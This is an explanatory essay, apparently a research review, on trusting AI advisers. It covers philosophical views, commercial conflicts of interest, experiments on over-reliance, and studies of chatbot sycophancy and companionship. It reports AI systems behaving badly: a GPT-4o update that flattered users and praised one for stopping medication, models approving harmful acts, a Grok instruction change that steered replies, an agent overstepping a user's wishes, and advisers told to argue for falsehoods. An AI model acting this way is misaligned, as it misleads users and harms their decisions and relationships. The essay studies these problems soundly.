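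In *Real and Fake Testimony*, Fricker (2023) calls all such machine speech fake testimony, including the spoken directions from her phone. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) proposes treating an AI system *as if* it were a human witness where this helps, without claiming that it is one. A user could then ask the usual questions about a witness, such as whether it is reliable on the subject and whether it tends to flatter, while remembering that, unlike a human witness, it won't be embarrassed if she catches it saying something false.

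### Are chatbots indifferent to truth?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced without concern for whether it is true, unlike lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to hide it. Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the term to chatbots in a 2024 article, *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They prefer it to "hallucination" because that word suggests a system that normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it, when the same process produces both the true sentences and the false ones.

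Magnus makes a similar charge. He argues that a chatbot has a model of how people talk but no separate model of what they are talking about, so telling it to answer truthfully only adds words to the prompt. He predicts that a model trained on chess games and conversations about chess might play well for a while, then make an illegal move or start telling an anecdote about Bobby Fischer.

There is some evidence against this. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on written records of games of Othello, a board game, and found signs that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that their model was trained only on games, while a chatbot is also trained on arguments about the game's history and essays on Shakespeare's *Othello*. That is a good reason to expect a chatbot's picture of the world to be patchy, but not a good reason to deny that it has one.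 His argument is also out of date in one respect, because many current systems can look up a source before they answer.

A thermometer has no concern for truth either, but nobody calls its readings bullshit, because someone designed it to track the temperature. The same could be true of a chatbot if its developers trained it for accuracy. *Architecting Trust* concedes that current systems pursue accuracy only as a means to something else. For example, a model may check that a citation exists because its training rewarded doing so. The check is just as useful to the user whatever the reason for it. The charge of indifference to truth is more serious where training rewarded answers that people liked. That is more likely with questions such as whether to forgive a sister, because developers have no correct answers to train against.

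### What a user can check

*Architecting Trust* sets out conditions that an AI adviser would have to meet to deserve trust. Its authors work at Google, which makes such systems. A man in England might, for example, ask a chatbot whether he needs planning permission for a garden shed.

The adviser should first be competent in the subject, and the authors want agreed standards for each field before companies release a system widely. The man could try five planning questions to which he already knows the answers, but a chatbot that gets one answer in ten wrong would still get all five right 59% of the time. If it got one in fifty wrong, he would need to ask about 150 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. Published test scores are of limited help because, as Magnus notes, reliability varies with the topic, the wording of the question and the version of the model.

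Competence also includes keeping up to date. When a system learns of a new pope, for instance, it should revise what it says about any of the Church's views that depend on him. The man can ask for the date of the rule and compare it with the government's website. He should also be able to count on the system to judge its sources, including other AI agents. He can open the links it gives him, but if one agent got its information from another, he probably can't see what passed between them.

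*Falsifiability* means that the system presents its claims so that others can prove them wrong. It should show its evidence and state what would change its conclusion. An ordinary user can do most here. If the answer is that a shed within two metres of the boundary must be no more than 2.5 metres high, he can measure the shed. He can't tell whether the system reached its answer the way it says it did. The paper acknowledges that a model's account of its reasoning may be a plausible story about an answer it had already reached. It also cites research in which explanations made people rely on a system too much.

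The paper also asks for *epistemically virtuous behaviour*, such as honesty, humility about what the system doesn't know, and a tendency to seek the truth. It judges this by what a system reliably does, whatever its inner states, and admits that current models are often overconfident. The man can ask the same question again in a new conversation. If the answer is different, he has reason to doubt the chatbot, though two matching answers could both be wrong. He can also falsely say that his builder disagrees and see whether the chatbot changes its answer without a reason.

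An AI adviser should suit what its user wants to know and understand. A man who asks a chatbot about planning permission for a shed is the best judge of whether he wants to learn planning law or just put up the shed, though he might be the last to notice if he were slowly becoming dependent on the chatbot. One proposal is for a system to ask a user what he thinks of the structure of his notes before it offers to turn them into an essay, at least if he wants that kind of help. Its proponents admit that some users would find this irritating.

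Finally, the authors want institutions around the system, including digital credentials that show who runs an agent, public records of corrections, and ways for users to get mistakes fixed. A user could check that a credential exists and learn from it who produced an answer, but he couldn't learn from it whether the answer is true.

An ordinary user needs outside help with much of this, as the patients Hardwig describes do with their doctors. The company that made the adviser has its own stake in what the user finds out.

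### The maker's interests

In Baier's example, customers can rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profit to make him guard against poisoned food. She adds that they may also trust him to want them unharmed, at least as long as this doesn't interfere with his profits. An AI company has similar reasons to avoid dangerous errors, which lose customers and attract lawsuits. It has less financial reason to tell a lonely customer to log off and ring her brother. *Architecting Trust* notes that the industry is moving towards business models that depend on keeping users, and that companies may neglect people's long-term interests if they optimize for short-term measures.

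Advertising adds another conflict. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It promised to label the advertisements, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence the answers. Users can see whether the advertisements are labelled and separate, but they can't check whether they influence the answers. In December 2025 Meta had begun, in most countries, to use people's conversations with its AI to choose which advertisements to show them.

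Steering can also happen without advertisers. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions. That change was so clumsy that users noticed it quickly, but they would probably not notice one that moved a hotel chain from fourth to first in a list of recommendations. Nguyen warns of this kind of "subterranean tinkering" with tools that people have stopped questioning.

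AI agents that act for their users can go wrong in more ways than those that only give advice. Baier describes a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. Even if he means well, he has taken on more than the parents entrusted to him. Similarly, a user who complains to an agent about her landlord may want only sympathy, and the agent would then overstep if it wrote to the landlord. If the agent's maker also earned a commission on new tenancies, the maker could profit from an agent that used its discretion to encourage her to move.

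### Should AI advisers have professional duties?

Human advisers have conflicts of interest too. A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation has a reason to recommend operating. The law and the professions respond by imposing duties. Doctors owe their patients reasonable care and must tell them about important risks. Lawyers must keep their clients' secrets and generally can't act for both sides in a dispute. In the United States, investment advisers must serve their clients' best interests and disclose conflicts. Members of all these professions can lose the right to practise.

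The case for similar duties on AI companies is that their users, like clients, know less than the adviser, reveal private things, and can't easily judge the advice. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued on such grounds that the law should treat companies that hold people's personal data as *information fiduciaries*, with duties of care and loyalty. AI could also help monitor the older professions. *Architecting Trust* describes an agent that would check a broker's advice for conflicts of interest and suggest questions for the client to ask, though it would be of little use if another broker were paying the agent's maker.

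A duty of loyalty to users faces serious objections. Lina Khan and David Pozen argued in 2019 that it would clash with the duties that company directors owe to shareholders, and might leave the underlying business model untouched. It is also hard to say when the duty would begin. A doctor's duty begins when they take on a patient, but a conversation with a chatbot may move from a soup recipe to chest pains in two messages. Companies that feared lawsuits might also refuse to answer medical and legal questions altogether, which would most hurt people who can't afford a doctor or a lawyer.

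This last objection applies mainly to duties of competence, which might make a company liable for any bad advice that a careful professional would not have given. A duty of loyalty could be narrower. It might forbid companies to take money for recommendations without telling the user, or to steer advice secretly towards their own products, and a company could obey both rules and still answer questions about chest pains. The European Union's AI Act already bans some manipulative and deceptive techniques, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, so a secretly sponsored hotel recommendation would probably escape it. Engagement would be harder to regulate, because a court can establish whether a hotel chain paid for its place in a list but would struggle to decide whether a chatbot's follow-up question was meant to serve the user or the company.

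## Experiments on how readily people follow AI answers

To find out what people do when an adviser gets something wrong, psychologists often use a *judge-adviser* experiment. A participant, the judge, answers a question alone, sees an adviser's answer, and then gives a final answer. If the answers are numbers, the researchers can work out the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

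Suppose a woman guesses that a jar holds 40 sweets, an adviser says 80, and she settles on 70. Her estimate rose by 30, and the gap between her first guess and the advice was 40, so the weight she gave the advice is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it.

The weight measures how far she moved towards the advice, not whether she was right to move. Moving by 0.75 helped her if the jar holds 75 sweets, but was a mistake if it holds 45. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports that people in past experiments typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser, even though averaging their own answer with the adviser's would have made them more accurate.

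Research on machine advice has found that people sometimes rely on it too much and sometimes too little. In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka used the term *automation bias* for the tendency to follow a wrong automated prompt, or to miss a problem because no prompt came. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen a forecasting program make mistakes tended to avoid it, even when it did better than a human forecaster. They called this *algorithm aversion*. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues found *algorithm appreciation*, in which people gave advice more weight if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that over-reliance is harder to measure with language models, because their answers can be partly right or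 a matter of opinion. Most recent experiments avoid this problem by using questions with one correct answer.

### Right and wrong answers alike

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments with 1,372 participants. They use the term *cognitive surrender* for the tendency to adopt an AI system's answer with little or no scrutiny. Their questions came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

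In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven such questions in a laboratory. About a third of them worked alone. The others could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, next to each question. Hidden instructions randomly made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. Participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

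Shaw and Nave found that people working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when it was wrong. The chatbot also raised people's average confidence to 77%, compared with 65% for those working alone. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot.

The 79.8% figure overstates how gullible the participants were. The planted errors were ones that people tend to make anyway, and participants working alone got more than half of the questions wrong. Someone who would have answered "10 cents" unaided still counts as having followed the chatbot if it gave the same answer. The drop in accuracy is a better measure of over-reliance because it excludes such cases. Accuracy fell by 14 percentage points over all questions. If the chatbot had no effect on questions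 where participants left the chat closed, the drop was about 27 points on those where they opened it.

Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test were less likely to do so.

### When following pays

These results sound alarming, but by the same figures having the chatbot often helped. Suppose it is right on a share *p* of the questions, and the gain and loss stay at 25 and 15 points. Access to it then changes a person's accuracy by

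25*p* − 15(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 15 points.

If the relationship is a straight line, the gain is zero when *p* is 0.375, so access helped as long as the chatbot was right more than 37.5% of the time (36% using unrounded figures). In the experiment, the chatbot was right about half the time. Participants with access to it got about 51% of the questions right, compared with 46% for those working alone. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, the gain would be 23 percentage points.

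The straight line is based on the assumption that people would follow an accurate chatbot no more readily than an inaccurate one. They would probably follow it more, but this makes little difference here, because even someone who copied every answer from a chatbot that was right 95% of the time would score 95%, about twice what people managed alone. Current models rarely get puzzles of this kind wrong, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system may be the best policy.

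Access to the chatbot also helped people who were short of time. In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. Without the chatbot, they answered 33% of questions correctly, compared with 47% for people with unlimited time. Participants with the 30-second limit who used the chatbot at least twice answered 71% correctly when it was right and 12% when it was wrong.

People in the experiments were bad at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, although the experiments don't show that it made their answers worse overall. This difficulty matters more when mistakes do more harm. If each answer the chatbot made worse did ten times as much harm as each answer it improved did good, it would have to be right about 86% of the time for access to be worthwhile. For questions about drug doses, the harm could be much more than ten times the benefit.

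### Giving up "I don't know"

People can also decline to answer, which Shaw and Nave didn't measure. In July 2026 Marcoccia and colleagues reported five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always write "I don't know". The researchers chose details that the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

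In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. In another experiment, the advice appeared unprompted, as AI summaries do above search results, and participants declined 35% of the time without it and 1% with it. When participants weren't paid for accuracy, those without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and those with it got 9.2%. In one of the experiments, participants also rated their confidence, which averaged 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without.

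Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't have been sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Someone whose chatbot is usually right about films has some reason to believe it about a turtle, and the newer models the researchers tried were often right on all but the hardest question. Participants also had little reason to admit ignorance, since a wrong guess carried no penalty. The fall in right answers is harder to excuse, because it means that some people would have answered correctly without the advice.

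In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. On average, answering made money only when a participant was more likely to be right than wrong. In one of these experiments, people without AI declined 41% of the questions and got 27% right, which works out to a loss of about 3 cents over the six questions. People with AI declined 8% and got 16% right, for a loss of about 36 cents.

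### Feedback and payment

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people learn to ignore a bad adviser after seeing it fail a few times. Participants chose between two answers to each of 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and said how sure they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The adviser was usually an AI model instructed to argue for a given answer, true or false, as persuasively as it could. It was right in all of the first four conversations for some participants and wrong in all four for others. The fifth conversation tested what participants had learned from this record.

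In the third experiment, the AI argued for the wrong answer to the fifth question, which the participant had already answered correctly and with great confidence. Among participants who had learned the correct answer after each of the four earlier conversations, 67% gave in to an adviser that had always been right before, and 21% to one that had always been wrong. Among participants who got no feedback, 38% gave in to the adviser that had always been right and 48% to the one that had always been wrong, a difference that could be due to chance.

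Feedback had only a limited effect. In the first experiment, 61% of participants sided with the adviser on the last question, which they were unsure about, even though they had just seen it fail four times. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, so they relied on it without trusting it much. Participants who said they knew the subject well were no better at resisting the advice, but those who enjoy thinking hard, according to a questionnaire, were somewhat better.

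People without feedback could still recognize some bad arguments. In the early conversations of the third experiment, when the AI disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 48% of the time if it wasn't. But its false claims didn't seem to make them trust it less later. In some older experiments with human advisers, people learned to discount poor advisers without feedback. The advice in those experiments was often numerical, which may have made poor advisers easier to spot. An adviser who dates the US Constitution to 1450 obviously doesn't know the answer, but it's harder to tell when an adviser picks the wrong answer out of two, especially if he can defend it fluently.

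Shaw and Nave combined feedback with money in their third experiment. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for other participants, and followed its right answers slightly more often. But they also did better without the chatbot. They were right 64% of the time when they had to answer alone, compared with 42% for the others. This raises the break-even point, the chatbot accuracy above which access helps, to about 53%, so access to a chatbot that was right only half the time no longer helped them.

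Paying Marcoccia's participants for accuracy, without giving them feedback, made them ask for AI advice less often. But those with AI still got only 16% of the questions right in one experiment, up from 11% without payment, and 14% in another, up from 7%. Feedback looks more effective than payment, though the tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

People often can't get feedback on whether an AI's answer was right. A cook finds out the same evening whether a chatbot's recipe works, but a man who changes career on a chatbot's advice may wait years for the result, and even then he won't know whether to blame the advice or a recession. Jones and colleagues add that some historical, political and personal questions never get a definite answer.

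### Arguments and explanations

An AI system's argument persuades people more than its answer alone does. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, some participants saw only a line giving the supposedly correct answer, without talking to the AI. On the last question, 17% of them switched to that answer, compared with 42% of those who had talked to the AI.

In the fourth experiment, some advisers were other participants, who had the same instructions to persuade. Across all conversations, including those where the two sides agreed from the start, people ended up with the AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's answer 65% of the time. On the last question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. When the adviser's answer was false, the AI persuaded participants 63% of the time and the humans 33%.

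This is some evidence that people are worse at resisting an AI's errors than a person's. But the human advisers were strangers with no special knowledge, and about half the time they had to argue against their own original answer. Their messages were also about a quarter as long as the AI's. A sister or a family doctor might have been much more persuasive, whether right or wrong.

If arguments are this persuasive, explanations could make over-reliance worse. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people eight hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each with an AI's answer, and asked them to judge whether the answer was right. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants had finished secondary school, but most of them couldn't solve problems at this level. Each of five groups saw something different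 along with the question:

| What participants saw | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The answer and the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| The answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

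Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures support this only weakly for one-sided arguments and not at all for the full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points but did not change acceptance of wrong ones. Arguments on both sides helped most with wrong answers. But with 25 people in each group, each judging four wrong answers, the difference between 54% and 47% is about seven judgements and could easily be chance. Still, asking a chatbot for the best case against its own answer takes a user almost no effort.

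People were also poor judges of which explanations had helped them. When they rated the model's full reasoning as helpful, they accepted its answer 87% of the time, but they were right about the answer in only 56% of those cases.

### A trial with medical scenarios

In all these experiments the researchers supplied the question. People with a real problem have to describe it themselves, and if they do that badly, even an accurate adviser may not help them much. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain medical cases drawn from ten scenarios. Participants had to say what condition the patient might have and what the patient should do, such as see a GP or call an ambulance. Some used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used any source they liked.

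When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the comparison group.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants had often given the chatbots incomplete or wrong information, and that the chatbots had sometimes misled them (Nature Asia, 2026). This differs from cognitive surrender, since some of the problems arose before participants had a good answer to follow. Someone who forgets to mention that her headache came on within seconds could follow a chatbot's advice exactly and still stay at home when she needs an ambulance.

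Bean and colleagues tested models from 2024 and first posted their results in April 2025. Their conclusion that people are better off with a web search or their own judgement therefore applies to chatbots that are now more than two years old. Newer models make fewer errors, but that may not help users enough, because the older models already recognized nearly every condition when given the full description. A chatbot that asked about the right symptoms, as Microsoft's MAI-DxO does with simulated cases, might help more.

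### Puzzles, planted errors and small stakes

Most of these experiments used puzzles or trivia that people knew little about and had little reason to care about. A woman who asks about her own lease, by contrast, cares about the answer and may remember a clause that contradicts the chatbot. Personal dilemmas often have no correct answer to score people against, so *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) looked at which AI advisers people preferred to consult.

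Planting errors could make these experiments overstate or understate the harm done by ordinary chatbots. A chatbot that is wrong half the time, or nearly always, does far more damage than one that is seldom wrong. But frequent errors also give people more chances to become suspicious, so people may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The AI that Jones and colleagues used was also instructed to argue for false answers, so it may have been more persuasive than a chatbot that has made a mistake.

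The stakes were also low. Jones and colleagues paid nothing extra for accuracy, and the researchers who did offered cents per question, plus a $20 lottery in one case. Most experiments also kept people from checking the answers. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help, and Jones and colleagues excluded anyone who admitted to using it. The researchers needed these rules to isolate the effect of the AI, but they also prevented people from taking the obvious step of looking up a doubtful answer or asking somebody about it. Experiments with such rules can't show how many people would, for example, ring the tax office before following a chatbot's tax advice if they stood to lose £3,000.

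## Experiments on flattery, companionship and turning away from human confidants

In most of the experiments above, chatbots gave people wrong answers because researchers had told them to. Commercial chatbots also tend to side with the user, though nobody deliberately built in this bias. It is hardest to spot on personal questions, where there is no answer key and the chatbot has only one person's account. It may also affect relationships, because someone who gets used to a listener that always agrees might start to find friends and family difficult to talk to.

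### How approval turns into agreement

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that developers use *reinforcement learning* to make a model's high-scoring replies more likely. The scores often come from a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict which of two replies people will prefer. Suppose a man asks whether he was right to skip his cousin's wedding. One reply says he was. Another, equally well written, asks how his cousin took it. If 55 of 100 raters prefer the reply that agrees with him, the reward model learns to score agreement slightly higher. In the standard formula, the difference in score is the logarithm of the odds, ln(55 ÷ 45), or about 0.2.

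Reinforcement learning can turn this slight preference into a strong habit. Developers usually penalize a model for straying too far from its earlier behaviour, and a number called β sets the size of the penalty. If the training runs its full course,

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(difference in score ÷ β)

If the model used to agree half the time and β is 0.05, the odds of agreeing rise from 1 to about 55, so it now agrees 98% of the time. The model hardly ever asks about the cousin, even though the raters were almost evenly divided.

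Raters also judge a reply as soon as they have read it. If the man never rings his cousin and the two of them stop speaking, nobody goes back to change the rating. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from three companies, and found that human raters and reward models sometimes rated convincing flattery above the truth.

OpenAI combines several scores, including whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. In an update to GPT-4o, which it finished releasing on 25 April 2025, it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of its main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a made-up example, a candid reply gets 0.8 on the main score and 0.5 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. The candid reply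 gets the higher total only if the users' score makes up less than a third of the weighting.

As well as complimenting people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI. It congratulated one user who reported stopping prescribed psychiatric medication. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

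Before the release, OpenAI's tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt it was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem, because users like a model that flatters them.

### Flattery in a single conversation

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models approve of what people do. The researchers used 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful actions (such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document), and 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the writer in all 2,000 posts.

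They report that the models affirmed people's actions 49% more often than humans did, which appears to mean 49 percentage points. On the requests for advice, humans approved 39% of the time, and the models approved 48 percentage points more often. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases, while the readers never did.

The readers' score of zero comes from how the researchers chose the posts, so any disagreement with the readers could only count as flattery. On the other two sets, the researchers counted only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved. For a typical model, that left about 1,430 of the 6,560 harmful statements. The models approved of 47% of those, or about a tenth of all the statements, which is still a lot for acts like forging a signature.

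Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being at fault in a quarrel taken from the Reddit forum and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behavior. In the other, they discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. All participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise mend things. The table shows how many points flattery changed each rating.

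| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or a machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Half of those who had received flattery apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. People trusted the flattering AI 6 to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Many called it objective or fair. Neither a warm tone nor a label saying who had written the reply changed how people judged the quarrel, although they thought less of a reply when they believed an AI had written it.

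The main weakness is that no group talked to a neutral chatbot. The chatbots that didn't flatter people criticized them, so some of the difference may come from people backing down when told off. In the live chats, nobody determined who had been at fault either. If a woman's flatmate had been stealing from her, a chatbot that talked her into apologizing would have advised her badly. The imagined quarrels avoid this problem, but participants had no pride or friendship at stake, which may be why flattery had a larger effect on them than on people in the live chats.

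People don't always trust a flattering assistant more. In a 2024 experiment by María Victoria Carro, participants trusted an assistant less when it behaved sycophantically. This may be because they could check what the assistant told them, which people can't do when they ask who was right in a quarrel.

### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) is the best experimental test of displacement so far. It reports five studies with 3,075 Americans and compares a flattering version of GPT-4o with a neutral one. The researchers made the neutral version by using a second AI step to remove any affirming language from the model's replies.

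In a study of 228 people, participants wanted understanding and encouragement much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but wanted practical information equally from both. In another study, 391 people talked over a problem with one of the chatbots. They rated the flattering one higher for understanding and encouragement, which they would normally look for in a friend, but no higher for information.

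The researchers then asked 592 people to name the person they would usually go to with such a problem. After talking to the flattering chatbot, they expected to need slightly more effort to make this person understand them, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were somewhat larger when the confidant was a friend or relative rather than a partner.

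In the main trial, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one that questioned their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the person was considering or had already done something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that approval could do harm.

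Each week, participants rated on a seven-point scale how inclined they were to take personal problems to their chatbot and to people close to them. They were more inclined to turn to people, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller in the flattering group than in the neutral one. The flattering group was also less satisfied with its social life, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. The two groups did not detectably differ in how much time they spent with other people.

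These effects are small. Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary), was 0.19 for advice and 0.20 for satisfaction. With a *d* of 0.20, a random person from the neutral chatbot group would be more satisfied than a random person from the flattering chatbot group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if flattery had no effect. The evidence for both differences is moderate. If flattery had no effect, chance would produce gaps this large about 3% of the time for advice and 2% for satisfaction, after corrections for multiple comparisons.

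The researchers can't compare either result with the group without a chatbot, because they measured both outcomes weekly but surveyed that group only at the start and end of the trial. The trial therefore shows what flattery adds to an AI adviser, but not whether having an AI adviser draws people away from their friends. A neutral chatbot might also have drawn people away somewhat, or it might have sent them back to their friends with a clearer idea of what to say.

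The shift towards AI advice also appeared early and then held steady, whereas a habit would be expected to build up week by week. Only the participants' feeling that the chatbot understood them grew, even though it remembered nothing from one conversation to the next. According to the researchers' analysis, the flattering group was less satisfied because its chatbot made them feel almost as understood as their friends did. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot, compared with 0.13 points in the flattering group.

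Ibrahim and colleagues tested another explanation, that people now thought worse of the person they had complained about. In an extra study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make them blame that person more. This seems to conflict with the results of Cheng and colleagues, but those came from a comparison with a critical chatbot.

Lastly, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without knowing which was which. Of these, 54.6% liked the flattering one best, well above the third expected by chance. Those who preferred it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot more often said its advice was objective.

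The researchers argue that small effects could matter if hundreds of millions of people experience them, which is true if the effects last. But if people adjust to an agreeable chatbot, the total effect could be close to zero, and three weeks is too short to tell whether they do.

### Companions and loneliness

Experiments on companionship have had mixed results, partly because they compare chatbots with different things. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos online. In a week-long version, people felt less lonely after each day's conversation. Other researchers reported in 2024 that people felt more heard after reading an AI's reply than after reading a human's, though they felt less heard if they knew an AI had written it.

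In such comparisons, the human is usually a stranger whom participants meet only once. For a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues instead had first-year university students text either a randomly chosen fellow student or a friendly chatbot every day for two weeks, while others kept a short journal. Students who texted another student became less lonely, but the chatbot helped little more than the journal. A fellow student can also become a friend, a benefit that a 15-minute experiment would miss.

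In March 2025 researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The voices seemed at first to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage faded among people who used them a lot.

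In the most alarming result, people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the trial. But the researchers did not decide how long each person would spend with it. Someone whose boyfriend moved out in the second week may have become lonely first and talked to the chatbot more as a result. Because everyone had a chatbot, the trial also can't show whether four weeks with one is better or worse than four weeks without.

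### Acting on the advice

People can enjoy a chatbot's company without following its advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain. Most participants spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a health, career or relationship problem, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. The researchers later asked participants what they had done.

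Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, which suggests that people readily say they followed any tips they are given. Among participants with the most severe problems, 62% reported following the advice. Giving the chatbot personal details about the participant raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%.

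None of this shows over-reliance, because the advice was rarely bad. The researchers' software screened every reply and replaced any that looked harmful. Only 0.09% of messages contained potentially harmful advice, which 22 people would have seen without the screening. Participants also judged whether they had followed the advice, which could have been to leave a job or to go for a walk. No group took the same problem to a friend, so the trial can't show whether people follow a chatbot's advice more readily than a friend's.

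The advice did little to improve how people felt. Those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse for a while than those who had discussed a hobby, but the difference was gone after two to three weeks. The advice could still have been useful, since someone who finally sees a doctor about her knee may be no happier two weeks later.

Some evidence suggests that AI advice compares well with what strangers offer online. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) took 50 posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline and asked people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and fitness coaches, to rank the replies without knowing who had written them. These raters placed replies by GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the ones Reddit users had voted best, and the gap grew when they considered long-term benefit. But they never saw what happened to anyone who took the advice,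 and a stranger on Reddit is a weaker comparison than a friend who knows the person's history, such as which exercise plans they have already abandoned.

### A chatbot that remembers

Many chatbots now remember what their users have told them, which could make them harder to give up. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, September 2026) reports a trial at Google DeepMind in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. One version of the chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire, and the third received no information about the person.

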